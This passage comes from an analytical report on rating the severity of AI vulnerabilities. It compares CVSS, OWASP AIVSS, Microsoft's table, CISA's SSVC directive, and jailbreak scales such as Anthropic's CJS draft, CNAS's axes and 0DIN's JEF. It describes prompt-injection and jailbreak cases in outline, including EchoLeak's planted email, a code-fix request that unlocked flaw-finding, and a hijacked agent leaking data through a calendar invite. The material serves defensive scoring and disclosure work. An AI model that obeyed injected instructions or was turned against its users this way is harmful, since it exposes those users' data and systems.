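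Scoring user interaction as "required" would have been defensible, because the attack needs the victim to use Copilot. A social media post quoted in Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* describes the malicious email sitting unread until someone asks the assistant a routine question. People call the attack "zero-click" because the victim never opens the email. CVSS 3.1 offers only "none" or "required" for user interaction. The "passive" level in CVSS 4.0 fits better, because it covers people who help an attack along by using a product normally.

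The record doesn't explain why the two assessments differ on scope. Microsoft's answer makes sense if Copilot is a separate system from the mailboxes and documents it searches, and the NVD's makes sense if Microsoft 365 is a single product, so the difference doesn't mean that either organisation misunderstood the attack.

Microsoft's full assessment also includes optional metrics that lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1 because there is no proven exploit code and an official fix exists. A news report that gives EchoLeak a 9.3 is quoting the base score without these adjustments.

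### Where agent exploits fit badly

Suppose an injected instruction works one time in five. Under version 3.1, low attack complexity means an attacker can expect repeatable success, so a strict scorer might rate the complexity high, which would cut EchoLeak's score from 9.3 to 7.5. But the attacker can send more emails, so another scorer could reasonably rate it low. Version 4.0's attack requirements metric covers attacks that may need several launches against one target, but it has only two values. An attack that works one time in five therefore gets the same score as one that works one time in 500, so a report still has to give the success rate separately.

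The harm an agent can do depends on its tools and permissions, which vary between customers. The same assistant might search only a public handbook at one company and a finance director's mailbox at another. The CVSS base score reflects a reasonable worst case across all deployments, and customers can adjust it for their own with environmental metrics. A supplier or security company that publishes one score for everyone cannot make that adjustment, but it can at least list the permissions it assumed.

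Some agents ask the user for approval before they act. CVSS 4.0 treats accepting such a prompt as active user interaction, which lowers the score. The lower score is fair if the prompt shows what the agent is about to do. It is much less fair if the prompt mentions only a calendar update but the agent also forwards a file, or if users see fifty prompts a day and accept them all. If a user has turned on automatic approval, the same flaw needs no interaction. To justify the rating, a report should include the text of the prompt and the product's default approval setting.

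It can also be unclear where an agent ends and another system begins. In one of OWASP's worked examples, false data from an infected laptop leads an agent at a water treatment plant to shut off a city's water supply. OWASP counts all the harm as damage to the vulnerable system, which gives a CVSS score of 6.9, or Medium. Another scorer could treat the pumps as a separate system that the agent controls. A more basic problem is that most people would rate the loss of a city's water as more severe than Medium.

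### How reliable CVSS scores are

People who use CVSS disagree about ordinary software too. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2023) surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they scored some metrics inconsistently even for very common types of flaw. In a follow-up survey, 59 of them scored the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings. Some of the disagreement between scorers is therefore noise in each person's own judgement. The unclear boundaries of agents probably make this worse, but the study did not test this.

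Base scores are also weak predictors of which flaws attackers will exploit. *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (Allodi and Massacci, 2014) found that choosing what to fix by high CVSS score, under an older version of the standard, was no better than choosing at random. FIRST later compared the scores of 139,473 CVEs in October 2023 with the exploitation attempts recorded over the next 30 days. Attackers had tried to exploit about 4.0% of the flaws that scored 7 or more and about 1.2% of the rest. The score was therefore somewhat informative, but if an organisation had urgently fixed every flaw rated High or Critical, about 96% of those flaws would have had no recorded exploitation attempts that month.

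This criticism applies more to how people use CVSS than to CVSS itself, which FIRST presents as a measure of severity, not risk. But a security company that puts "CVSS 9.3" in a headline usually wants readers to infer urgency, which the score doesn't measure.

Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks against LLMs*, applied CVSS and other scoring systems to 56 published attacks on language models. They had three language models score every attack and averaged the results. The scores varied little between attacks, which suggests that the metrics miss much of what distinguishes them. However, human experts might have given more varied scores. The study also covered attacks on models in general, and CVSS may distinguish better between agent exploits, because these affect files and accounts in ways a scorer can examine.

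### OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System

The most developed extension of CVSS for agents is OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the current version, 0.8, to 19 March 2026. AIVSS starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it according to ten characteristics of the agent, on the theory that an agent's abilities multiply the harm a technical flaw can do. Each characteristic scores 0 if absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present.

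One of OWASP's worked examples involves an attacker who gradually changes the goal of an online assistant over many conversations until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is only 2.1. OWASP then rates the assistant as follows:

| Characteristic | What it measures | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acting without human approval | 0.5 |
| Tools | Number and power of outside tools | 0 |
| Language | Ordinary language directing what the agent does | 1 |
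| Context | Decisions based on broad information about its surroundings | 1 |
| Non-determinism | Different outcomes from the same input | 1 |
| Opacity | Difficulty of tracing why it acted | 1 |
| Persistence | Memory kept between sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Taking on other roles or permissions | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Working with other agents | 0 |
| Self-modification | Changing its own goals, tools or code | 1 |

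The ratings add up to 6.5. AIVSS uses the total to close part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (total / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones, and 0.67 for strong ones. In this example, OWASP uses the default values of 0.97 and 1, so the uplift is (10 − 2.1) × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98 and the AIVSS score is 7.1, rated High.

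The ratings are useful even if one doubts the final number, because the scorer has to record the agent's tools, memory and autonomy, which CVSS does not require. OWASP also says that when the uplift is large, the owner should restrict what the agent can do, because its powers are causing more of the danger than the technical flaw.

The AIVSS arithmetic makes almost every flaw look urgent but does little to help organisations decide which to fix first. OWASP's ten examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, including one Low and three Medium. Their AIVSS scores run from 7.1 to 10.0, so all of them are High or Critical. OWASP says the adjustment can significantly change the order in which organisations should deal with flaws, but in its examples only one pair of differently scored flaws changes places.

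Some characteristics may not make an attack more dangerous. Non-determinism, for instance, always raises an AIVSS score, but an attack that works only sometimes is less reliable for the attacker. Non-determinism can also make a flaw harder to find and repair, and a defender would want to know which effect applies. In the assistant example, five full points come from characteristics that many chatbots have, such as language and opacity, and an assistant with no tools that gives inaccurate answers is rated High.

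The mitigation factor reduces the whole AIVSS score, including the CVSS score that OWASP describes as a "baseline risk floor". One of OWASP's examples has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9. With strong protections, which have a factor of 0.67, the AIVSS score would be 6.6, well below the CVSS score. OWASP acknowledges that the value of 0.67 is provisional and comes from agreement among the designers, and it plans to adjust it using data from real deployments.

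Disagreements about CVSS also affect AIVSS scores. OWASP rates user interaction for the assistant's flaw as "active" because the attacker has to converse with the assistant. But the CVSS metric concerns people other than the attacker, and nobody else seems to take part here. Changing the rating to "none" raises the CVSS score from 2.1 to 6.3. The AIVSS score rises to 8.6, but its label remains High, so a reader who saw only the label would not notice the mistake.

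OWASP warns users not to average AIVSS scores and recommends comparing severity bands instead, because the step from 5 to 6 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. This is sensible advice, but the AIVSS formula adds and multiplies ratings with the same problem. Until somebody tests whether independent scorers agree on AIVSS scores, or whether the scores predict actual harm, the ten ratings are more informative than the total.

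### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft also publishes a severity table for AI flaws that doesn't require calculating a score. It rates a prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without any user interaction. If the attack needs one or more clicks, the rating is Important. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, Microsoft treats the finding as a content issue and assesses it under separate rules.

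In the same table, Microsoft also rates copying a confidential model through its normal interface as Critical, for example, and extracting other users' confidential inputs as Important. Getting a model to reveal its system prompt is out of scope. Microsoft also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, and reserves the right to change its classifications.

Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) explains the reasoning behind the table. It argued that severity depends on how a product uses the manipulated output and who is affected. Getting text into a model's prompt was not a vulnerability unless it substantially changed the model's behaviour, and an attack whose results only the attacker could see was out of scope. These rules help a bounty programme close weak reports quickly. They also exclude many jailbreaks, in which only the attacker sees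 the answer but may use it to harm someone else. Other scales cover those jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes one from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

Microsoft's table is easier to apply than CVSS because it rates vulnerabilities by consequences that a demonstration can prove, and it doesn't require a judgment about scope. But the rating still depends on what counts as user interaction. EchoLeak is Critical if the victim's question to Copilot counts as ordinary use, and Important if it counts as a step in the attack. The table is also coarse, since an injection that steals one calendar entry and one that steals every document a user can open could both be Critical.

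The two systems can also give the same flaw different labels. STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) lists another Copilot data leak, CVE-2025-53787, which Microsoft rated Critical although its CVSS score was 7.5, or High. A security company could accurately quote the first label and a critic the second, so a report that quotes a severity label should name the system it comes from.

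### Decision trees and the US government's new rules

A severity score leaves its reader to decide what to do. Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a decision tree instead. The answers to a few questions about a flaw lead to an action, such as repairing it immediately or waiting for the next scheduled update. Suppliers and users can have different trees because they make different decisions.

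On 10 June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to use this approach. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding directive, sets the deadline for repairing a flaw according to four questions:

- Is the vulnerable system publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain partial or total control of the system?

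None of the four is a CVSS score. *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the directive as a move away from CVSS, and CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* presents the directive's deadlines as an SSVC table. CISA says it issued the directive because agencies should concentrate on the most dangerous flaws and because attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch and an attack. CISA publishes answers to the last three questions for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out which of its systems are exposed.

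The four questions have 16 possible combinations of answers, which lead to five outcomes. Tenable, which sells vulnerability management software, lists the outcomes as repair within three days with a forensic check for signs of an earlier break-in, within three days without the check, within 14 days, within 60 days, and at the next system upgrade. A flaw that attackers have not yet exploited can have a three-day deadline if the system is exposed, the attack can be automated and the attacker would gain total control.

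In its SSVC assessment of EchoLeak, CISA found no exploitation, judged that attackers could automate the attack, and rated the technical impact as total, according to GCVE's copy of the record. An exposed system with these ratings would have a deadline of three days. But Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that CISA first rated the impact as partial, on 11 June 2025, with the new rating recorded three days later. SSVC counts the disclosure of all of a system's information as total impact, so the rating depends on whether the system is Copilot's entire store of company data or only what one user can see. Microsoft and the NVD disagreed over scope because of the same boundary problem, which SSVC's decision tree doesn't remove.

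The question about exposure also fits agents poorly. An assistant may seem unexposed because only logged-in employees can use it, even though it reads emails from anyone. For prompt injection, it would be more useful to ask whether an outsider can put text where the agent will read it.

A patching deadline is of little use for EchoLeak anyway, since agencies could not patch Copilot themselves. They could restrict the data it searched or stop using it until Microsoft had patched it. But suppliers of hosted services will come under similar rules. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, responded to the directive in June and requires adoption of its matching rules on finding and repairing flaws by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

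SSVC also depends on CVSS more than the headlines suggest. *SSVC just got teeth*, from Securin, another security vendor, points out that software can derive the answers on automation and technical impact from a CVSS assessment. If an analyst misjudges an agent's boundaries in CVSS, the mistake may carry over into the SSVC decision tree. SecurityWeek quotes a commentator, Greene, who welcomes the move away from CVSS but objects that the directive's model ignores whether a flawed component gives access to more privileged systems. This omission matters particularly for agents, whose main purpose is often to connect previously separate systems.

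The best argument for extending CVSS is that organisations already use it. Scanners report CVSS scores, contracts use them to set repair deadlines, and bounty programmes base payments on them. A single extended score can be used in all these ways, whereas a decision tree requires facts about each deployment that an outside researcher won't have. The evidence for AIVSS in particular is still weak, because OWASP has shown how to calculate the score but not that it leads to better decisions.

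Decision trees make it easier to see why people disagree. If one person arrives at a three-day deadline and another at 60 days, they can find the question they answered differently, while two people with scores of 7.1 and 8.6 may have to compare a dozen ratings. But one uncertain answer can change a deadline by weeks, and nobody has yet shown that people answer these questions about agents more consistently than they assign CVSS ratings. OWASP is drafting an SSVC method for agents that it intends organisations to use alongside AIVSS.

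The person who finds a flaw and the organisation that runs the agent know different things, so it makes sense for them to use different methods. The finder can publish the full CVSS assessment as well as the score, with a reason for any answer that another expert might dispute. The organisation can then use the permissions listed in the evidence record to check whether its own agent has the same access, whether outsiders can get text to it, and whether it asks for approval before acting. For EchoLeak, such a report could have given the score as 9.3, or 8.2 if the victim's question to Copilot counts as user interaction. A company that had kept Copilot away from confidential files would have known that neither score reflected its own risk.

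## Scoring the severity of jailbreaks

CVSS rates damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems, and a jailbreak often causes none. Suppose a user gets a chatbot to write ransomware. The chatbot's servers keep running, no data leaks, and the user gains no extra access. Someone who applied CVSS strictly would score the jailbreak 0. The harm comes later, on other people's computers, and depends on what the answer lets the user do that he couldn't do before.

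We can't judge how much harm a jailbreak could cause just from knowing that a safeguard failed. Anthropic deliberately sets Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, and some jailbreaks unblock only those. In its June 2026 post on the model's return, Anthropic called these jailbreaks minor and distinguished them from narrow harmful ones, which unblock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. It considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then to be minor.

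Anthropic argues that without a common scale, developers have no agreed way to decide which findings are most urgent, and governments have no agreed way to decide when to act. The dispute that took Fable 5 offline was an example of both problems.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

On 2 July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it is developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and has five levels: CJS-0 (Informational), CJS-1 (Low), CJS-2 (Medium), CJS-3 (High) and CJS-4 (Critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

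A grader first rates the jailbreak on four axes. The point ranges below come from an article by 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, titled *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026).

| Axis | What the grader judges | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools and information | 0 to 4 |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on | 0 to 2 |
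| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and prompting skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to produce a working attack | 0 to 2 |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | 0 to 2 |

Capability gain is scored first because a score of zero ends the process, and the finding is rated CJS-0 however broad, easy or well known the technique is. A score of 4 means that the model's output is as good as a cyber expert's or makes experts much faster, and that misuse would have severe consequences. The score is lower if many of the outputs are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones, because the attacker still needs expertise.

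A technique gets 0 for breadth if it works on only one vulnerability. According to 新智元, it gets 2 if it works across several fields, such as finding flaws, writing malware and building attack tools. Ease of weaponization is about skill with language models and capability gain is about skill in hacking, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other.

A technique gets full points for discoverability if it is public or so easy to find that it is effectively public. It gets none if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a middle level for techniques that standard red-team effort would uncover.

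The grader adds up the points, to a maximum of 10, and converts the total to a level. Mitchell reports that a total of 0 is informational and that the highest totals are CJS-4. Neither Mitchell nor 新智元 gives the cut-offs in between.

Graders may raise the calculated level at their discretion but never lower it. This prevents a developer from lowering a high score afterwards, but the developer can still award low points at the start. Anthropic's reasons for raising the level include an output that is dangerous by itself, such as a critical and hard-to-find flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. Graders may also raise the level if the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability that would take a long time to patch, or if it becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unresolved findings.

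Anthropic plans to use the scale to decide how fast it responds. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity.

### The Log4Shell example

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging library built into a huge number of programs. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic's draft describes hypothetical cases in which a jailbroken model finds this flaw at different times.

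The draft assumes that in December 2021 no other tool or model could find Log4Shell. 新智元 reports that a jailbreak that gets a model to find the flaw at that time is rated CJS-4 if an ordinary user can trigger it and CJS-2 if it takes an expert with elaborate prompts. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero and the same jailbreak is rated CJS-0. The model behaves essentially the same way in all three cases.

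The difference between the two 2021 cases is harder to explain. 新智元 attributes it to what the expert already knew. But Anthropic assumes that nothing else could find the flaw at the time, and it counts prompting skill under ease of weaponization. If both cases get all four points for capability gain, the expert's version must score lower on the other axes. It would still have at least four points but be rated only CJS-2. A jailbreak that does something no other tool can do could therefore be rated Medium because few people can use it.

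A grader could also raise that rating, because Log4Shell was the kind of flaw that Anthropic gives as a reason for discretion. So two careful graders could justify different ratings, CJS-2 and CJS-4, for the same jailbreak on the same day.

### Scoring the Amazon finding

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to find software flaws by asking it to fix code, and Anthropic reported that weaker models could match the results. If Anthropic's retest was fair, the outputs in Amazon's report score zero for capability gain and the finding is rated CJS-0. 新智元 reaches the same conclusion and adds that, by this scale, Fable 5 did not need to go offline.

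That rating is reasonable for the flaws in the report. It is less certain for the technique, which might also expose flaws that only the strongest models can find. A grader who thought so could give one point for capability gain, and would then have to score the other axes. The points in this table are judgements, not Anthropic's ratings.

| Axis | Published facts | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models matched the reported outputs, but nobody has published results on harder flaws | 1 (assumed) |
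| Breadth | The request worked on several flaws, in old and new code, but Anthropic calls the technique narrow | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | An ordinary request was enough, but turning the results into test scripts took several manual steps | 1 |
| Discoverability | Researchers found the technique within two days of release and reported it privately | 0 to 2 |

The total is between 3 and 5, but it would be 0 if capability gain were zero. The other three axes therefore count only if there is some capability gain, and whether there is any is the most disputed fact about the finding.

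The discoverability score is a range because the draft supports both extremes. A trusted reporter kept the technique private, which suggests 0, but a request to fix code is so obvious that it was effectively public, which suggests 2. The press has since described the request, so the score today is 2. Axios reports that Anthropic officials defended the company by telling the government that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could achieve the same thing. On the CJS scale, other models' ability to do the same lowers the score for capability gain, but the technique's simplicity raises the scores for ease and discoverability.

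Graders' discretion to raise a level could also matter. Willison (2026) quotes an argument that nobody can remove this ability without making the model worse at fixing bugs. If that is right, the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability, which is one of Anthropic's reasons for raising a level. However, Anthropic had a new classifier for the technique in under three weeks. The draft doesn't make clear whether graders may raise the level of a finding whose scoring stopped at zero.

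### Problems with the design

Anthropic wants the levels to rise exponentially, but graders add the points in equal steps. A jailbreak that gives attackers only a slight advantage but is broad, easy and public gets 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7 points. One that matches the best human experts, works on several types of flaw, takes moderate skill and is private might get 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6. It's far from obvious that the first should rank higher. Publishing the four ratings alongside the level would at least let readers see such trade-offs.

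The baseline also changes over time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) warns that an advanced cyber capability today may later become common defensive practice. Anthropic has a good reason to use a moving baseline, since a government deciding what to do now needs to know what attackers would gain now. But somebody then has to rescore old findings, and the draft sets no timetable for that. A CJS level without a date or a list of the tools the grader compared will soon be misleading.

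The choice of baseline can also lead a grader to score a dangerous technique as CJS-0. Suppose one new jailbreak works on two equally strong models from different companies. If the grader scores each jailbroken model as though attackers already had the other, neither adds to what attackers can do, and both findings are CJS-0. The grader can avoid this by comparing each jailbroken model with what attackers could do before anyone discovered the technique.

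Publication raises the discoverability score, so a finding can gain up to two points without any change in the model or the technique. Anthropic includes this axis to measure how soon a jailbreak could become a real-world problem, and publication does hasten that. But a low score given while the finding is private may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. The grader can solve this by giving two totals, one for the technique while it is private and one for after publication.

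The CJS has no separate axis for success rate. In June, Anthropic wrote that a jailbreak needing many retries should score low for ease of weaponization. The July draft emphasises the effort and skill the attacker needs. Suppose a technique works on 5% of attempts, and a script resends it until it succeeds, with almost no human effort. The technique would score low under the June wording but could score high under the July wording. A report should therefore state the success rate alongside the CJS level.

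Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that the four axes ignore deployment. The same jailbreak poses a different risk in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can control a company's production systems. That is true, but the second case is an agent exploit, which CVSS or AIVSS can score, because the attacker is misusing the model's access to somebody else's systems. An attacker who only wants the model's answer can pick whichever deployment suits him. The objection is strongest for products that offer attackers both useful answers and access to somebody else's systems, and graders may need to give those products a jailbreak score as well as a CVSS or AIVSS score.

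The companies that drafted CJS expect others to use it to grade their models. Anthropic has invited criticism from academia, civil society and government, and describes the draft as a starting point for a standard. The newsletter Resilient Cyber would prefer to move the work to a body such as OWASP, though its author is a founding member of OWASP's AIVSS project. That project's founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so the move would reduce the developers' influence without ending it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS but want researchers to be able to appeal a developer's grade to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and the override would appear in published statistics. In the longer term, they want a third party to do the grading.

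### CNAS's axes and 0DIN's formula

CNAS published its own four axes for scoring severity on 26 June, a week before Anthropic's draft. It describes levels on each axis instead of assigning points, and it wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the grading.

Universality ranges from a single prompt, through many prompts in one domain, to many prompts across several domains. Depth records whether the jailbreak works in a single exchange, in a longer conversation or throughout a long task the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks measures how dangerous the output is. At the lowest level, the output is mild or already available, and at the highest, it helps with severe harms that would otherwise be out of reach. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, from one sophisticated team to anyone who can copy a published prompt.

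CNAS gives no formula for combining the axes. The government would base its response on the whole assessment. Its options would range from a patch for the single jailbreak, to identity checks on users, to cutting off public access. It could also help likely targets strengthen their defences, which is useful when nobody can fix the model quickly. Leaving out a total score avoids false precision, but two agencies could draw different conclusions from identical ratings.

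0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, needs a number because it ranks jailbreaks and decides which ones qualify for payment. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)* uses this formula:

JEF score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.3 × subjects + 0.3 × fidelity)

The first three variables are the shares of vendors, models and subjects on which the jailbreak works. If it can't be adapted to other subjects, the subject share is zero. Fidelity is the average quality of the answers, from 0 to 1. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak affects three of five vendors, seven of ten models and two of three subjects, with a fidelity of 0.8. The vendors contribute 1.5 points, the models 1.05, the subjects 2 and fidelity 2.4, so the score is 6.95.

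0DIN currently has five standard tests, covering illegal drugs, chemical and biological weapons, and copyrighted text. Software checks each answer for specific details and scores it out of 100. Other people can repeat these tests, which is an advantage over scales that depend on a grader's opinion.

The formula is still sensitive to 0DIN's choices. 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly* scores a jailbreak published by the security company HiddenLayer at 7.06, even though its average fidelity was only 41%. The jailbreak worked on five of seven vendors and nine of 15 models, but 0DIN capped the totals at five vendors and ten models, so it counted these shares as 100% and 90%. With the actual shares, the score would have been 5.9. 0DIN has since raised its cap on models to 31, so anyone comparing an old score with a new one should check how 0DIN counted.

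JEF also has no baseline for what a user could do without the model. One test is whether a model will reproduce the opening chapter of a Harry Potter book, which anyone can find in a library. An earlier version tested whether models subject to Chinese government censorship would recount facts about the Tiananmen Square crackdown. Either response breaks the developer's rules but gives the user no dangerous capability.

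### One finding on three scales

A hypothetical jailbreak makes one company's model find many types of serious software flaws that no public tool can find. It keeps working through long agent tasks but doesn't help with anything besides finding flaws. An expert needs two days of careful prompting to use it, and the person who found it has told only the model's developer.

| Fact | CJS | CNAS | JEF |
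|---|---|---|---|
| Finds flaws that no public tool can | Capability gain 4 | Unlocks: top step | Not measured |
| Works on many types of flaw but no other task | Breadth 1 | Universality: many prompts in one domain | Subjects 0 |
| Works in long agent tasks | No separate axis | Depth: top step | Not measured |
| Takes an expert two days | Ease of weaponization 0 | Diffusion: bottom step | Not measured |
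| Only the finder and developer know it | Discoverability 0 | Diffusion: bottom step | Not measured |
| Affects one model from one vendor | No axis | No axis | Vendors 0.2, models 0.03 |
| Result | 5 of 10 points | Two top steps, one middle, one bottom | 0.5 out of 10 |

The jailbreak's JEF score is close to zero because none of the standard tests involves hacking. Even if 0DIN added such a test and the answers scored 90% for fidelity, the total would be only about 3.2. A low score makes sense for a programme meant mainly to find techniques that affect many vendors, but it would badly mislead an official who took it as a measure of danger.

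Suppose the finder simplifies the technique to one prompt and posts it online. The CJS total rises from 5 to 9, and CNAS's diffusion rating rises from the lowest step to the highest. The JEF score stays the same because the prompt still works on only one model and on none of the standard subjects. If the finder instead discovers that the original technique works on four other vendors' models, the JEF score rises by at least two points, but neither CJS nor CNAS has an axis that measures this change. The omission matters because one company's fix would leave the other four models exposed.

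For a cyber jailbreak, the CJS axes are the most useful way to describe the danger, provided the report also names the affected models and says whether the technique works in agent tasks. JEF is better suited to ranking techniques that work on models from different companies.

### Biological and chemical harms

As of early December 2026, no revised draft of the CJS appears to have been published, and no other developer appears to have formally adopted it. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave called for other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. They suggest that public rubrics draw on standards such as BioTIER where they exist.

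Anthropic already had a severity threshold for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons, though not a full scale. In May 2025 it defined the most concerning jailbreaks as universal ones that extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information on most questions within a domain. This definition covers the breadth and quality of the answers, but not how they compare with what an attacker could find elsewhere.

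0DIN has gone further in automating the scores. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes modules added in March for chemical and biological threats and genetic manipulation. Each module measures how much prohibited content a model's answer contains. An answer can contain many of the expected details and still not work in a laboratory, so a high score is evidence that safeguards failed, not that the user could build a weapon.

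Capability gain is harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity. A tester can run a scanner and a jailbroken model on the same code and count the flaws each finds, but can't safely let volunteers try to make a pathogen. Graders have to rely more on specialists' opinions and harmless substitute tasks, which leaves more room for disagreement about whether there is any gain.

Other recent projects rate models or systems instead of individual jailbreaks, so they can't grade a single finding. *AI Security Leaderboard* (August 2026) compares how hard it is to jailbreak different models on biology, radiological and nuclear topics, and cyberattacks. It also cites research on the "jailbreak tax", the drop in answer quality that jailbreaks can cause. That drop disappears as models become more capable, so graders shouldn't assume that a jailbroken answer is worse than an ordinary one. The MLCommons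 benchmark also compares systems, and Maple and colleagues recommend reading its scores alongside measures of capability, since a system that does nothing is safe by default.

### Whether graders agree

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether independent graders give the same jailbreak the same CJS level. The closest evidence comes from a different scale. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) grades what a hijacked agent did, from L0 (no harmful effect) to L6 (a chain of increasingly harmful actions). The levels in between depend on whether the action is reversible, whether it affects other people and whether it gives anyone new access.

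The study shows why severity is worth measuring separately from success. One defence removed an agent's email tool and cut the attack success rate from 40% to 0%. But in one run, the agent leaked information by inviting the attacker to a calendar event. The benchmark checked only for an email, so it counted the attack as a failure, although the attack scored L4 on the severity scale.

Owiredu-Ashley then gave three AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, plain descriptions of 188 runs and asked them to apply the scale. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Each model's ratings matched those of Owiredu-Ashley's own grading program in 86% to 97% of runs. But high agreement can hide a shared mistake, and here all three models rated every L6 chain as L4 because they rated the worst single action and missed the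 escalation.

These results probably overstate how well graders would agree on CJS. Half of the runs were harmless, and logs recorded what the agent did in every run. CJS graders have to judge what an attacker could have done without the jailbreak, which no log records. The surveys of CVSS users found that human experts disagree even when scoring vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

A fair test of CJS would give graders from developers, government and universities the same evidence on a few dozen jailbreaks, and compare the points they gave on each axis before any discussion. It should include many findings with little or no capability gain, because a one-point disagreement at that level decides whether a finding is CJS-0 or goes on to full scoring.

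## Reporting to the developer and agreeing when to publish

Someone who finds a flaw has to decide which channel to report it through, what terms to accept, how long to wait before publishing, whom else to tell and how much to publish. The first two choices limit the rest. A researcher who signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) to enter a bounty programme may give up the right to publish the finding or warn other developers, so it makes sense to plan for publication before sending anything.

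### Finding a channel

Many AI companies have no channel for reports. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for disclosure policies at 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They chose the companies from lists compiled by Gartner, a market research firm, because many businesses exaggerate their use of AI. They searched bounty platforms, websites' standard security contact files and the wider web, and found 168 policies. They recorded which AI flaws each policy accepted or refused, and used archived copies to trace changes up to August 2025.

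The study found no public reporting channel at 96 companies, or 36%. Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports under published rules but did not pay, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Model developers did better, with 48% mentioning AI flaws and only 8% lacking a channel.

Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three groups. The 46 "proactive" companies explain how they handle AI reports. Nine, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, actively encourage such reports but may still exclude some kinds of flaw. Another 29 just add AI products or flaws to their existing lists, and eight, including OpenAI at the time, direct AI issues to a separate channel that doesn't pay. The 115 "silent" companies accept vulnerability reports but don't mention AI. Of the 103 "restrictive" companies, 96 have no reporting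 channel and seven, such as Tripadvisor, refuse AI reports.

Most of the companies labelled "restrictive" may never have decided to be, since 93% of them had just published no policy. Having no policy also doesn't mean that a company refuses reports. The companies without one include Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and had already repaired a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. The groups are also approximate, since the proactive companies and the seven that refuse AI reports add up to 53, five more than the study's count of companies that mention AI.

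How a finder describes a flaw may affect whether a company accepts the report. Among the policies that mentioned AI flaws, all nine that listed unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Ten of 14 accepted prompt injections, but only three of 11 accepted jailbreaks. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the finder of an agent exploit should begin with its effect, such as an outsider reading a customer's files, and then explain the prompt injection.

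### What the largest developers offer

Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for jailbreak reports in August 2026. The table uses their account for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and the companies' own terms for OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Developer | Software flaws and agent exploits | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public security and safety bounties | Private biological programme, up to $50,000, with an NDA; other jailbreaks mostly excluded |
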